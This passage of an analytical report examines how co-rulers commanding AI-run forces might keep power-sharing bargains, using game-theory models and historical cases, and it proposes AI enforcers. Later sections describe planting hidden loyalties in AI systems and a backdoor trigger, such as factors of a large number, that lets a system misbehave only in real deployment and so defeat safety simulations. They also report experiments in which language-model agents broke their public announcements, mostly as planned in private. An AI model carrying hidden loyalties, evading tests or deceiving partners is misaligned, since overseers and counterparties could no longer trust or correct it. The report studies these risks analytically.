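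The speed of an attack might matter more than α. In the trio with 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, if fighting costs nothing, the middle ruler deters the strongest from attacking the weakest by being ready to join the weakest. If the attack is over in ten minutes, the middle ruler may not have time to decide. The strongest can then expect 0.60 instead of 0.50, as if the middle ruler had chosen to stay out. The middle ruler could order his machines to intervene automatically, but then a quarrel between any two rulers could draw in the third before anyone had thought about it.

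### The Politburo and the Second Triumvirate

After Lenin died in 1924, seven men shared the leadership of the Soviet Union in the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Polborn and Polborn recount how Stalin first allied with Zinoviev and Kamenev to stop Trotsky from succeeding Lenin. In 1925–26 he joined Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky to expel Zinoviev and Kamenev, and Trotsky didn't intervene. Trotsky lost power next, and in 1929–30 Stalin turned on Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky. All six of Stalin's former co-rulers later killed themselves or were killed on his orders.

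Stalin's allies helped him repeatedly and then became his victims. This is hard to reconcile with Acemoglu and colleagues' model if the members knew how strong Stalin was. In the model, anyone who would become the next victim refuses to join, so the group reaches its final membership in one step. Polborn and Polborn explain the allies' choice as a gamble that could have succeeded, as it can for two equal plotters. Trotsky's failure to intervene also fits a model in which rulers sometimes wait out a fight.

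But Stalin's allies may have misjudged him. Polborn and Polborn note that few observers in 1924 would have named him as the Politburo's most powerful member. If Zinoviev thought he was stronger than Stalin, even the model with certain outcomes predicts that he would join him. Stalin also grew stronger as he filled the party with his own appointees, whereas both models hold relative strength fixed. Svolik's account of a dictator who gains power unnoticed better explains this growth.

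The Second Triumvirate divided the Roman world between Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus, who was clearly the weakest. After several years of peace, Octavian moved against Lepidus in 36 BC, and Antony did not intervene. Octavian then defeated Antony. Polborn and Polborn think this closely fits their case of two well-matched rulers and a much weaker third, in which the strongest attacks the weakest and the other does not intervene.

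Antony's expectations are less clear. In the costly version of the example, the middle ruler stays out because he expects peace with the winner, but Octavian and Antony were at war within five years. Antony may have misjudged Octavian, or been too busy in the east to help Lepidus. Lepidus also lost largely because his legions went over to Octavian, which obedient machines would not do.

Polborn and Polborn chose both cases to illustrate the kind of struggle they wanted to model, so we can't use them to estimate how often ruling groups end this way. Still, men with a great deal at stake sometimes joined or tolerated plots that made them the next targets.

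### Leaving resistance to someone else

A ruler can also take over without a plot if each of his colleagues leaves it to someone else to stop him. Allies can enforce a deal by threatening to rebel, but they face a free-rider problem because rebellion is dangerous for whoever starts it, and everyone benefits if it works.

Suppose one of five co-rulers takes 0.05 of the prize from each of the others, and stopping him would use up resources worth 0.08. The four victims lose 0.20 in total, so they would gain by stopping him together, but none of them would gain by stopping him alone. In a group of three, a ruler who took the same 0.20 would have to take 0.10 from each victim, so either victim would have reason to stop him alone.

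Even when one victim would be willing to act alone, he may wait for another to do it. Suppose each loses 0.05 and any one of them can stop the cheat at a cost of 0.02. If n victims decide separately and all behave alike, the chance that nobody acts is

0.4<sup>n/(n − 1)</sup>,

where 0.4 is the cost divided by the loss. With two victims it is 16 per cent, and with four it is 29 per cent. A single victim always acts, because he has nobody to wait for.

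Very small groups should therefore be better at resisting a colleague who takes too much, provided they notice. Their members also have fewer people to consult. But Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that elites who lack cohesion can have little influence over an autocrat even when he shares a great deal of power with them. Earlier work had assumed that sharing power made it easier for elites to coordinate. Co-rulers might well lack cohesion, since each has his own forces and reason to suspect the rest.

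V-Dem, a research institute that tracks democracy and autocracy, describes a related trade-off in the coalitions that support regimes. Broad coalitions make it harder for challengers to coordinate, and the regime is less likely to fall if one faction defects. Regimes that rest on very small coalitions can look stable but often collapse when one key group of insiders withdraws. These coalitions consist of social groups and factions, so the comparison with three or five individual rulers is loose.

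A small group is also easier to divide. In a trio, a ruler who wants to take over can isolate one colleague by making a deal with the other to stay neutral. In a group of five, the same deal with one colleague leaves three who might resist, although each of them may wait for the other two to act.

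## Bargains the rulers could keep by themselves

Nobody can enforce an agreement between co-rulers, so the agreements most likely to last are those that each ruler gains more by keeping than by breaking. Several such arrangements exist, and each deals with a different cause of fighting. Most of the historical versions also depended on followers in some way, so a few rulers who had machines instead would have to find a substitute for the followers' role.

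### Dividing the means of force

A promise of money alone is the weakest kind of deal. In *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue that an arrangement shares power only if it both divides the benefits and shifts power towards the weaker party, so that the ruler would lose something by breaking the deal. Saudi Arabia gives citizens well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics, but the jobs don't give citizens any power to stop the government from taking them away. Likewise, if A commands all the robots and promises B 40 per cent of the income, A can stop paying at any time.

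A country with strong institutions can protect such a promise by giving the weaker party some control of the budget or letting a court rule on disputes. Where institutions are weak, a promise to respect them is no more believable than a promise to pay. In 2019 Sudan's army promised elections within 39 months, but little prevented it from breaking the promise, and Meng and colleagues describe it as still in power in 2022.

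The remaining option is for the dictator to share control of armed force. He can put someone else in charge of the defence ministry, or let former rebels keep their weapons, which Meng and colleagues call giving away guns. A defence minister deals directly with senior officers, so he can threaten a coup if the dictator tries to take away his share. This addresses the commitment problem, because it gives the dictator a reason to keep sharing. But the minister could also stage a coup to take everything.

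*The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Paine 2024) gives the example of Chad, where the three main warring parties agreed in 1979 to divide the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry among themselves and to merge their armies. Before they had reformed the army, the defence minister used his troops to attack the government, and he won in 1982.

In Paine's model, a ruler faces an opposition that is only sometimes strong enough to revolt. He can buy it off with a temporary gift or share power with it. Sharing power guarantees the opposition a minimum income from then on but also raises its chance of winning a revolt.

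A ruler in this position may prefer to fight while his rival is still weak. Suppose B would win a fight with probability 0.2, and d is 0.1. A can expect 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 from fighting now. If A first gives B enough robots to raise B's chance to 0.5, B can insist on 0.45 from then on, leaving A at most 0.55, so A fights instead. Both would do better with a deal that gave B 0.25, but B can't promise to be satisfied with 0.25 once he has the robots. If both are very patient, A will arm B only if this raises B's chance by no more than about 11 percentage points, the same limit as for any other sudden shift in power when d is 0.1.

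The hope of a better deal later can also lead to a fight. An opposition that expects a share of power later has a reason to accept a gift now and wait. But if the ruler knows it will wait, he has no reason to share power yet, and if he is never going to share power, the opposition does better to revolt. Under some conditions, the only equilibrium in Paine's model is one in which the ruler unpredictably shares power or doesn't, and the opposition unpredictably accepts a gift or revolts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a revolt is worth 0.30 to B, gifts alone 0.25, and gifts followed by a real deal 0.40. B waits only if he thinks the chance of a deal is above one in three, so a ruler who keeps delaying risks a revolt if B becomes less optimistic.

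Arming the opposition can still make the deal last, as intended. Paine shows this by extending the model so that the ruler occasionally gets a chance to cancel the deal, and assuming that he gets fewer such chances when the opposition is better armed. But the arms don't help if they improve the opposition's prospects in an attack by more than they protect its share. The deal also fails if the opposition needs so many arms that the ruler would rather fight than hand them over.

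Paine notes that in Africa, members of ethnic groups with posts in the central government attempt coups more often than members of excluded groups, and succeed more often. Scholars disagree about whether this makes sharing posts a mistake. According to Meng and colleagues, Roessler expects conflict because he assumes that a ruler's promises remain unreliable after the ruler shares posts, while Meng expects stability on the assumption that some concessions stop the ruler from accumulating power. Few scholars have studied why such promises are more reliable in some countries than in others.

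When a deal lasts, an observer can't easily tell whether the rulers keep it because of threats or because they have come to accept its rules, since nobody has to carry out a threat that works.

Co-rulers already have armies, so they would have to hand over weapons only to correct an imbalance. But they would lose a safeguard, because some officers would have fought to keep their minister in his post but would probably have refused to storm the palace for him.

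A substitute would have to be a physical limit on the rulers' forces. B could defend his factories with fixed guns and short-range robots, and keep no transport that could carry them to A's factories. His forces would then protect his share without threatening A's. A's inspectors could check for transport aircraft more easily than for hidden instructions in software, but an automated factory might be able to build the aircraft in weeks.

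Meng and colleagues also point out that a weaker party can punish a ruler by leaving instead of fighting. Traders in medieval Europe could hide their wealth from the king, so many kings gave towns charters and seats in parliament in return for taxes. Co-rulers would have no traders to lose, but B might run power stations that A's data centres need. He could cut off the supply for a day over a small breach of the deal and for a month over a large one. That would give him a penalty short of war, at least until A built his own power stations.

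None of this helps if a ruler won't share power on any terms. Meng and colleagues describe a model in which a ruler refuses to share even though he knows this will eventually lead to war, because a rival he keeps weak may take a long time to become dangerous, and until then he has everything to himself. An old co-ruler who doesn't expect to live that long has even less reason to compromise.

### Slowing a shift in power

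A ruler who is about to become much stronger can sometimes avoid a preventive attack by growing more slowly, as Paine observes about several models of war between states. Powell's model can be used to calculate how slow that growth must be, though the figures here were calculated for this report and Powell did not publish them.

Suppose A and B start evenly matched, d is 0.1, and A's chance of winning rises in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.8. The values are averages per period that give later periods less weight.

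1. B can expect 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 from fighting now.
2. At full strength, A can insist on 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which leaves B 0.28.
3. Until then, A can let B have the whole yield. If the rise takes n periods, B gets 1 in each of them and 0.28 in every later period.
4. On average, this is worth (1 − δ<sup>n</sup>) + 0.28δ<sup>n</sup> = 1 − 0.72δ<sup>n</sup> to B.
5. B keeps the peace if that is at least 0.45, so δ<sup>n</sup> can be no more than 0.55/0.72, or about 0.764.

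If δ is 0.9, the rise has to take at least three periods, because 0.9² is 0.81, which is too high, and 0.9³ is 0.729, which is low enough. If δ is 0.99, the rise has to take 27 periods. A gets nothing while he waits, but he still prefers waiting to war. When δ is 0.9 and the rise takes three periods, waiting is worth 0.52 to him and fighting at the start is worth 0.45. He would not gain by attacking partway through either.

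Two steps can provoke an attack even if neither would do so alone, so they shouldn't be tested separately. With δ at 0.9, a single shift provokes an attack only if it is larger than about 0.18. But B attacks when he faces two steps of 0.15, because after the first step A could hold out for what he will be able to demand after the second.

The same calculation for other values gives the minimum number of periods:

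| δ (discount factor) | d = 0.02 | d = 0.10 | d = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 45 | 27 | 7 |

How safe the rise is depends on how long it takes, not on how many steps it is divided into. If δ is 0.9 a year and d is 0.1, the rise has to last about two and a half years, whether A upgrades his forces every January or every week. Very patient rulers might have to spread it over decades. AI could easily improve faster than that, so A would have to hold back.

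The rulers could agree to cap, for instance, the computing power each uses for training or the number of robots each builds in a year. Only the threat of attack would make them keep the agreement, as it does the ruler in Luo's model.

Small breaches are hard to deter. If A exceeds the cap by 2 percentage points' worth of strength, fighting would hurt B far more than overlooking it. A will believe B's threat only if he knows that B would treat a small breach as the beginning of a large one. A mistake, or an honest disagreement about what counts as training, could then start a war. Luo finds a related trade-off, in which the tightest possible limit on a ruler brings some risk that the two sides fail to coordinate on it and fight. Communication helps them avoid mutual suspicion but makes it much harder for the ruler to commit to holding back. One plausible reason is that a ruler who can talk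 after a breach can also apologise for it, like the chairman who overstays his turn.

If the rulers share every upgrade, neither has to hold back, because both grow stronger and the odds stay the same. Suppose A has trained a system that would raise his chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8, and B will attack if he learns in time that A is keeping it for himself. With d at 0.1 and both rulers very patient, sharing the system is worth 0.5 to A. Keeping it is worth 0.72 if he isn't caught and 0.45 if he is. Sharing is therefore better for him only if the chance of being caught is above about 81 per cent, which would be hard for any inspection system to achieve when the secret is software.

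B may not want the gift either, since the copy could contain a hidden loyalty to A. The two rulers could reduce that risk by training the system together, with each side's engineers or machines monitoring the other's. But armies running the same software would share its flaws, and a third ruler who discovered one might disable them both. Each ruler would also be tempted to let the other pay for the research if they shared the results.

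Human armies grow slowly, which used to limit how fast a ruler could gain military strength. Co-rulers with AI could instead agree to limit chip plants, robot factories and power stations, and they would have a fair chance of noticing a breach. But these limits would achieve little if better software alone could decide a fight.

### Giving up strength

Two rulers who could easily remove a third may leave him alone because the weaker of the two expects to be the next victim. The stronger could reassure the weaker by destroying some of his own forces. *Elite Persistence, Power Struggles, and Coalition Dynamics* (Fan, 2023) models power struggles in which players form alliances and eliminate others but cannot make binding promises. Players can also destroy some of their own power, which Fan calls burning power. Fan finds that this allows a group to commit itself to a smaller ruling circle.

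Suppose three rulers have strengths of 5, 4 and 3. As in the coalition model with four rulers, the stronger side always wins, and the survivors divide the prize in proportion to their strength. At first the three are safe from each other. But if the strongest destroys a fifth of his forces, the top two become equal. They can then remove the weakest without fearing each other, and each gets half of the prize, instead of 42 and 33 per cent. By giving up strength, the strongest ruler has solved the commitment problem between himself and the second, at the expense of the third.

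The third ruler can anticipate this. Fan finds that outsiders hand power to the strong in advance to deter them from changing the regime, so the weak survive but power becomes more concentrated. If the weakest ruler in the example gives one unit of his strength to the strongest, the three have strengths of 6, 4 and 2. The strongest now gets half of the prize anyway, so he has nothing to gain from plotting. The weakest survives with 17 per cent of the prize, down from 25. But if the strongest gained any more strength, he could defeat the other two together.

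The strongest ruler also takes a risk if he burns power first. After he has cut his strength to 4, the middle ruler could cut his own to 3, join the weakest on equal terms, and remove the ruler who burned power first. The middle ruler would get half of the prize whether or not he did this.

Fan also finds, in *Essays of Game Theory and Its Applications in Political Economy*, that power often ends up in fewer hands, whichever way it shifts at first. An established elite is less persistent when the weak are productive or when there is an outside threat, but outside arbitrators do not make it less persistent. Weak co-rulers might lose whatever protection their usefulness gave them if machines could do all their work.

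A co-ruler who wanted to burn power would have to destroy something he couldn't quickly get back. He could publicly scrap ten thousand robots but rebuild them within months, and he could never prove that he had deleted the last copy of a program. Sending human soldiers home was a more lasting sacrifice, because recalling and retraining them took time. Destroying a chip plant would work better than scrapping robots because the plant would take longer to replace, but he might also lose much of his own income.

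Some rulers have instead looked for partners who were already weak. UC San Diego's *Coalitions of the Weak* describes research by the scholar Shih on Chinese generals who survived the purges of the Cultural Revolution, although their files labelled them "counter-revolutionary splittists". Shih argues that Mao relied on them to stay in power as he grew older and weaker. A general with such a file would presumably have found it hard to challenge him. This hold depended on the party taking the files seriously. A co-ruler with damaging information about a colleague can show it only to the other rulers, who may not care.

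### Punishing a majority that takes too much

Among five rulers, any three might try to take everything. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) studies players who repeatedly divide a dollar, where a large enough coalition can impose any division. The players can still keep to an equal split if later divisions depend on what each coalition did before. If a coalition breaks the arrangement, all of its members can expect to get nothing afterwards, so nobody wants to join it.

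This protection disappears if a winning coalition can make secret payments. Roughly speaking, its members can then pay each other in ways that the other players can't see or respond to, so the coalition takes the whole dollar in every period, however patient the players are. If every smallest possible winning coalition can pay in secret, the dollar goes to whichever players belong to all of those coalitions.

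Co-rulers could easily reward each other in secret. Giving an ally a province is public, but copying a program for him or lending him computing time may leave little trace outside the two rulers' own systems. In the past, the clerks and bankers who handled secret payments sometimes revealed them. A shared record of all transfers of computing power could serve the same purpose, if each ruler could check it. The threat also depends on the victims surviving to carry it out, and if three rulers kill the other two, the plotters have only each other to fear.

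### Hostages

When attacking first brings a large advantage, two rulers can make it less tempting by each placing something valuable within the other's reach. In the earlier example, where d is 0.2 and the attacker wins 70 per cent of the time, attacking is worth 0.56 and an equal share in peace is worth 0.5. If the attacker is certain to lose something he values at more than 0.06 of the prize, both rulers prefer peace. If he has an even chance of rescuing it in his opening strike, he must value it at more than 0.12.

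A good hostage is something its owner values highly and its holder can't use. An ordinary data centre is a poor hostage, because B could keep A's data centre and run his own systems on it. A better one would have machines that locked themselves permanently when anyone but A tried to use them. B could still threaten to destroy them unless A gave him a larger share, so A needs to hold something of B's of similar value. Each ruler also has to believe that the other's machines would carry out the threat even if the other ruler died in the attack.

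An older method is to put the rulers themselves at risk. Paine mentions that European kings often required nobles to attend court in the capital, where the king could watch them and prevent rebellions in their regions. A noble at court was cut off from the men he would have led. A co-ruler's army could start a war without him, so keeping him away from it wouldn't prevent an attack. But he would still be risking his life, and that may be the most valuable thing he could offer. If each ruler lived in a colleague's district, surrounded by the colleague's guards, he would have good reason not to attack his host.

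But the host could now kill his guest and lose almost nothing, so the arrangement is safe only if the visits are mutual and neither ruler can recall his own people first. Rulers might send their children instead, but this would protect the peace only as far as they cared about their children.

### Keeping forces apart

Distance works in the opposite way to hostages, by making each ruler harder to reach. With d at 0.2, two equal rulers can keep a stable deal if the attacker wins no more than 62.5 per cent of the time. Suppose a surprise attack wins 70 per cent of the time, but a defender with enough warning fights on equal terms. The deal is then stable if the defender gets that warning in at least three attacks out of eight. The rulers could pull their robots back from a shared border, fill the gap with sensors that both can read, and keep armed machines out of the capital.

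They could also divide the country, so that they have fewer decisions to share. Governments have often tried something similar by granting autonomy to a region. Meng and colleagues describe how Iraqi governments periodically made such deals with the Kurds in the north. The Kurds' militia, the Peshmerga, gave the central government more to lose by breaking these agreements. But when that government was weak, as it was after the wars of 1991 and 2003, the militia and the regional government allowed Kurdistan to become effectively independent.

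Paine recounts a similar experience among medieval kings, who had little money and so rewarded supporters with land. The supporters' heirs built up wealth and armies that the kings couldn't control. The French monarchy founded in the tenth century remained weaker for centuries than its most powerful duchies, such as Burgundy. Co-rulers who divided a country might not mind if it fell apart, since they have no common crown to defend, but they would worry if one part grew much faster than another, because separation doesn't slow a shift in power and makes it harder to see.

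A territory's inhabitants used to make it hard to take. Kurdish fighters were defending their own homes, and a conqueror of almost any region had to govern people who resented him. If machines do all the work in B's province, that resentment would matter little to A. B could make conquest less profitable by having his factories and power stations disable themselves if he lost control of them. But a false alarm could then shut them down, or an intruder could trigger the shutdown on purpose.

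Distance also gives no protection against an attack through a computer network. To get the same protection there, the rulers would have to run separate networks on different software and give up much of the convenience of a single economy. They would probably still trade, and every shipment of chips or robots across the border would be another chance to plant a hidden loyalty.

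## AI systems as enforcers of a bargain

Co-rulers could rely on each other's promises if something stronger than any one of them punished whoever broke the agreement. Earlier rulers had nobody suitable to appoint, because a human enforcer would have had his own ambitions and would have needed soldiers who might obey someone else. An AI system might enforce the agreement without having ambitions of its own or depending on such soldiers.

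*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, Forethought, 2023) suggests that people who disagree but are willing to compromise could jointly design AI systems whose goal is the compromise, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it. The idea is speculative, as the paper says, but it could solve commitment problems.

### How an agreement could outlast its makers

Forethought assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. It argues that institutions run by such systems could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. This claim is about technical feasibility, and Forethought's report says little about how likely anyone is to create such institutions. Co-rulers would only need an agreement that lasted their own lifetimes. Even that might take deliberate effort, because AI could speed up the changes that lead to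 wars and shifts in power.

The argument begins with the fact that an AI system can be saved and restarted. The rulers could discuss hundreds of hard cases with one, then consult the saved copy whenever a new question came up. A written treaty doesn't show what its drafters would have thought about a weapon that nobody had invented. Keeping copies in different places protects against damage. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of corruption and the errors are independent, a majority of three copies will be corrupted about three times in 10,000, and a majority of five about once in 100,000.

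The systems that carry out the agreement have to keep learning about the world, which might change their goals. Forethought proposes often resetting them to a tested state, having less experienced copies supervise them, and deciding important questions by majority vote among copies with different backgrounds. An institution that runs on such systems has no generals or officials who could help a coup. If it also has far more force than anyone else, outsiders can't overthrow it either.

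Two large conditions remain. First, developers must solve the alignment problem, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Forethought thinks an easier version would do here, because the systems need only human-level ability, their designers can use slow and expensive methods, and a close match to the intended goal may be good enough. It is still less sure of this step than of the arguments about storage and outside threats, and it can't rule out every way a system's goals might drift.

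The institution must also have uncontested military and economic dominance. Co-rulers don't start with such an institution, so they would have to create it out of their own forces.

### A jointly owned system with its own forces

Suppose the rulers agree on how to divide the prize and on a list of forbidden acts, such as attacking a colleague or exceeding a cap on computing power. They build and test an AI system together, and each transfers some of his robots to it. The system monitors all the rulers, fines them for small breaches, and helps defend any ruler who is attacked.

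An AI enforcer could save a deal that a shift in power would otherwise destroy. In the earlier example, where A's chance of winning was about to rise from 0.5 to 0.7, the deal failed because A would have had to accept about 11.05 when he could get 12.6 by force. If the enforcer has a 13 per cent chance of defeating him, force is worth only 10.96 to him, so he keeps the deal. B can then rely on it and has no reason to attack first.

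If A's chance of winning were about to rise to 1, he could expect 18 from force, and the enforcer would need a 39 per cent chance of stopping him when nobody else could. The rulers would therefore have to give the enforcer every improvement they gave their own armies.

The enforcer may not need to be stronger than all the rulers together. Take three equal rulers, two of whom plot against the third and trust each other to share the proceeds. They already receive two-thirds of the prize, so they attack only if they expect more than that. The exponent α again measures how reliably the stronger side wins. If the enforcer always joins the victim, it needs the following strength:

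| α | d (share destroyed) | Strength of the enforcer, if each ruler's remaining forces count as 1 | Share of his forces each ruler transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 16% |
| very large | 0.10 or 0.02 | 1.00 | 25% |

A small enforcer is also less dangerous if one ruler captures it. A ruler who controlled the enforcer in the first row would beat a single colleague 58 per cent of the time, while one who controlled the enforcer in the last row would almost always win.

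A machine has other advantages over a group of victims. It doesn't wait for somebody else to take the risk, as each of four victims might. It could also remove a chairman who overstays his turn even if he promises to leave next year, so he would gain nothing by promising. But then the machine must also refuse if the colleague whose turn he took asks it to let the matter drop, even though in ordinary life someone who has received a promise can release the person who made it.

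### Programs that read each other

The rulers could also do without a common enforcer. Each would hand control of his forces to a program, and each program would read the other's code before either acted.

For the two equal rulers in the earlier example, peace is worth 0.5 and a surprise attack 0.56, with d at 0.2. The victim of a surprise attack can expect 0.24, and if both attack, each can expect 0.40, so attacking is better whatever the other does. If each instead submits a program that keeps the peace when the other program is identical and attacks otherwise, neither wants to change his program, because a ruler who submits anything else can expect at most 0.40. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

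Requiring identical programs is too strict, because two honest rulers might write the same promise in different ways. A practical version has to work out what an unfamiliar program would do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can do this. They gave the models 239 programs written to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats, and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed the comments and disguised the programs' titles, and 84 per cent after they scrambled every name in the code.

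That level of accuracy might be enough to deter cheating. In the example, a treacherous ruler gains only if the other program fails to detect his treachery more than 62.5 per cent of the time. False alarms are a bigger problem. If each program mistakes an honest ruler for a treacherous one 12 per cent of the time, two honest rulers will fight in 23 per cent of cases. The 12 per cent is only an illustration, because the test measured overall accuracy, not the rate of false alarms. The programs in the test also weren't written to fool the model that read them, and a ruler's program might be.

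Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some copies only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. Each copy could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents. The programs examined each other's code most at the beginning, and later relied more on what had happened in earlier games. When the researchers simulated competition over many generations, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the purely self-interested agents took over.

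These experiments had two players, short readable programs and complete transparency. The neural networks that would run an army are much harder to read. The rulers could put the decision about war and peace in a short program that they all understood, but that program would still rely on neural networks to detect attacks. As with conditional disclosure, each ruler would also need proof that the program he had read was the one in control and that nobody could replace it later.

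### One agent for all the rulers

The most complete solution is for the rulers to merge their forces under one AI agent that acts for all of them. They would bargain once over how much weight the agent gives each ruler's interests, and afterwards no ruler would have a separate army to fight with.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves that fixing those weights permanently is inefficient if the people who build the agent have different beliefs. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Splitting the cake gives each only 20. Any robot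 with fixed weights leaves at least one of them expecting less than 27.

In general, an efficient agent does two things. It uses each person's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that person, and it shifts weight over time towards the person whose beliefs better predict what it observes. After an event, A's weight becomes

w<sub>A</sub>P<sub>A</sub> / (w<sub>A</sub>P<sub>A</sub> + w<sub>B</sub>P<sub>B</sub>),

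where w is a ruler's weight before the event and P is the probability he gave it.

The formula applies to a case that Critch does not discuss. Two rulers, A and B, start with equal weights. A thinks a foreign power has a 0.8 chance of attacking within five years, and B thinks the chance is 0.4.

1. If the attack happens, A's side of the calculation is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The weights become 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B.
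2. If it doesn't happen, A has 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 and B has 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The weights become 1/4 for A and 3/4 for B.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent divides the prize in proportion to the weights. Before the five years begin, each ruler expects, based on his own beliefs, to receive 0.58 of the prize, so both prefer this arrangement to a fixed half.

When the attack comes, B is left with a third. If he still has forces of his own and d is 0.2, he can expect 0.40 from fighting A, so he wants to withdraw. He can want this even if he still thinks he was right to accept the arrangement. He may think he was unlucky, or suspect that A knew more than he admitted or even provoked the attack. If A wins two more bets at the same odds, B's weight falls to 1/9.

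The rulers could prevent this by agreeing that nobody's share will fall below what he could get by fighting. With a floor of 0.40, A expects 0.56 before the event and B expects 0.52. Both gain less from betting, but the loser has no reason to leave. If the rulers have handed over all their forces, B can't leave by force and the floor is unnecessary. He would still have a motive to tamper with the agent.

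An efficient deal can still be unacceptable to one party. Critch points out that an agent that serves one person and ignores the other is also efficient in his sense. His theorem doesn't account for what each party could get by refusing to cooperate, and it assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. He also warns that they may misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they would do without a deal. Even with a merged agent in place of armies, the rulers have to agree on its initial weights while they have secrets and reasons to lie.

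### What happens when AI agents make deals

Several recent experiments tested whether language models cooperate and keep their word. In Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, six models played the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, then added different arrangements that might help. They scored the results so that 0 per cent meant everyone cheated and 100 per cent meant everyone cooperated:

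| Arrangement | How it works | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | The players meet once | 7% |
| Reputation | Players change partners but see what each partner did before | 23–32% |
| Repetition | The same players meet again | 59% |
| Mediator | A player can let a third party choose for him, according to a plan that everyone has seen | 70% |
| Contract | The players agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 80% |

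The mediator is like a single agent acting for several rulers, and the contract is like an enforcer that fines violators. The models had to propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that switched to whichever models scored best, cooperation rose to about 99 per cent or more under repetition, mediators and contracts.

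This is good evidence that current models can find and accept a deal if something will enforce it. But the game's software carried out every contract, so the experiment doesn't test whether an AI system could do the same. The models also had no way to attack the mediator.

Without enforcement, models often break their promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned nine models a publicly announced action in one of six games, then let each choose privately what to do. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6 per cent of cases, usually without acknowledging in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. However, the researchers had chosen the promises, and the rules did not make them binding, so a model told to play the game might reasonably have ignored them.

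The same group then let models make their own announcements. In Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, groups of five played ten rounds, and each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. How often it broke its word depended heavily on the game:

| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 61.9% |
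| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |

In the games where agents broke their word most, more than 90 per cent of the breaches were already in the agents' private plans. Some agents became more honest with experience. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Claude broke every announcement in the first round and only 6 per cent in the second. Broken announcements weren't always harmful. In the same game, Llama agents announced that they would order expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, which left the whole group better off.

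The result that matters most for co-rulers came from mixed groups, where some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as mere talk. This led to differences in payoff that appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten. Rulers whose systems came from different developers could have the same trouble even if nobody intended to cheat. They could reduce it by defining exactly which messages count as commitments and by testing their systems together before relying on them.

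Talk may still be useful. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) found that non-binding messages before a game mostly made four small models behave more consistently over repeated play. Consistent behaviour is easier to plan around, though it can also be hostile.

### Who builds it and who can override it

When five rulers build an AI enforcer together, any of them could try to corrupt it. If each has a 10 per cent chance of planting a hidden loyalty without detection, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Independent audits reduce this risk. Four independent auditors who each find a planted loyalty half the time would all miss it only 6 per cent of the time, but auditors who use the same tools may all miss the same thing.

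Forethought proposes testing a system in many simulated emergencies and inspecting its internal workings for signs that it is trying to work out whether the situation is real. It also describes how a system could defeat the simulations by misbehaving only when it sees something that it can easily recognise but testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. A ruler who planted such a trigger could keep the factors as his password. Detecting the trigger would depend on inspecting the system's internals, and nobody knows how readable those will be in future systems.

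These tests also assume an institution that already trusts its testers. Each co-ruler would want their own testers, and giving all these testers full access to the enforcer would show every ruler the enforcer's weaknesses.

The rulers must then decide who can switch the enforcer off. If any three of the five can, three plotters will switch it off before they attack. If all five must agree, a ruler who benefits from a fault in the enforcer can block the repair. Requiring four stops a plot by three but not one by four. Forethought suggests that an institution could resist every change except those made through an approved process, such as a vote. That is sensible, but it makes the voting rule the most important part of the agreement.

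Current models also have trouble judging who may cancel a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested agents in a simulated workplace, on the principle that the person who received a promise should be able to release the agent from it, whatever anyone's rank. Smaller models kept promises even after that person had released them. Larger models, and those that reasoned before answering, dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all the models obeyed a bystander who told them to reinstate a promise. An explicit rule about who had the right to release a promise corrected the excessive deference. The setting was scripted and the stakes were low, but an enforcer with the same weakness would stop protecting B as soon as A told it to.

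### While the forces change hands

An enforcer can't protect anyone until it works, and the rulers must give it some of their weapons before then. Suppose two equal rulers take turns transferring forces to it, each one's chance of winning a war is proportional to his forces, war destroys a fraction d of what they are fighting over, and the enforcer can't fight yet. The first ruler can safely transfer up to a fraction 2d of his forces before the other matches him. That is 40 per cent if d is 0.2 but only 4 per cent if d is 0.02.

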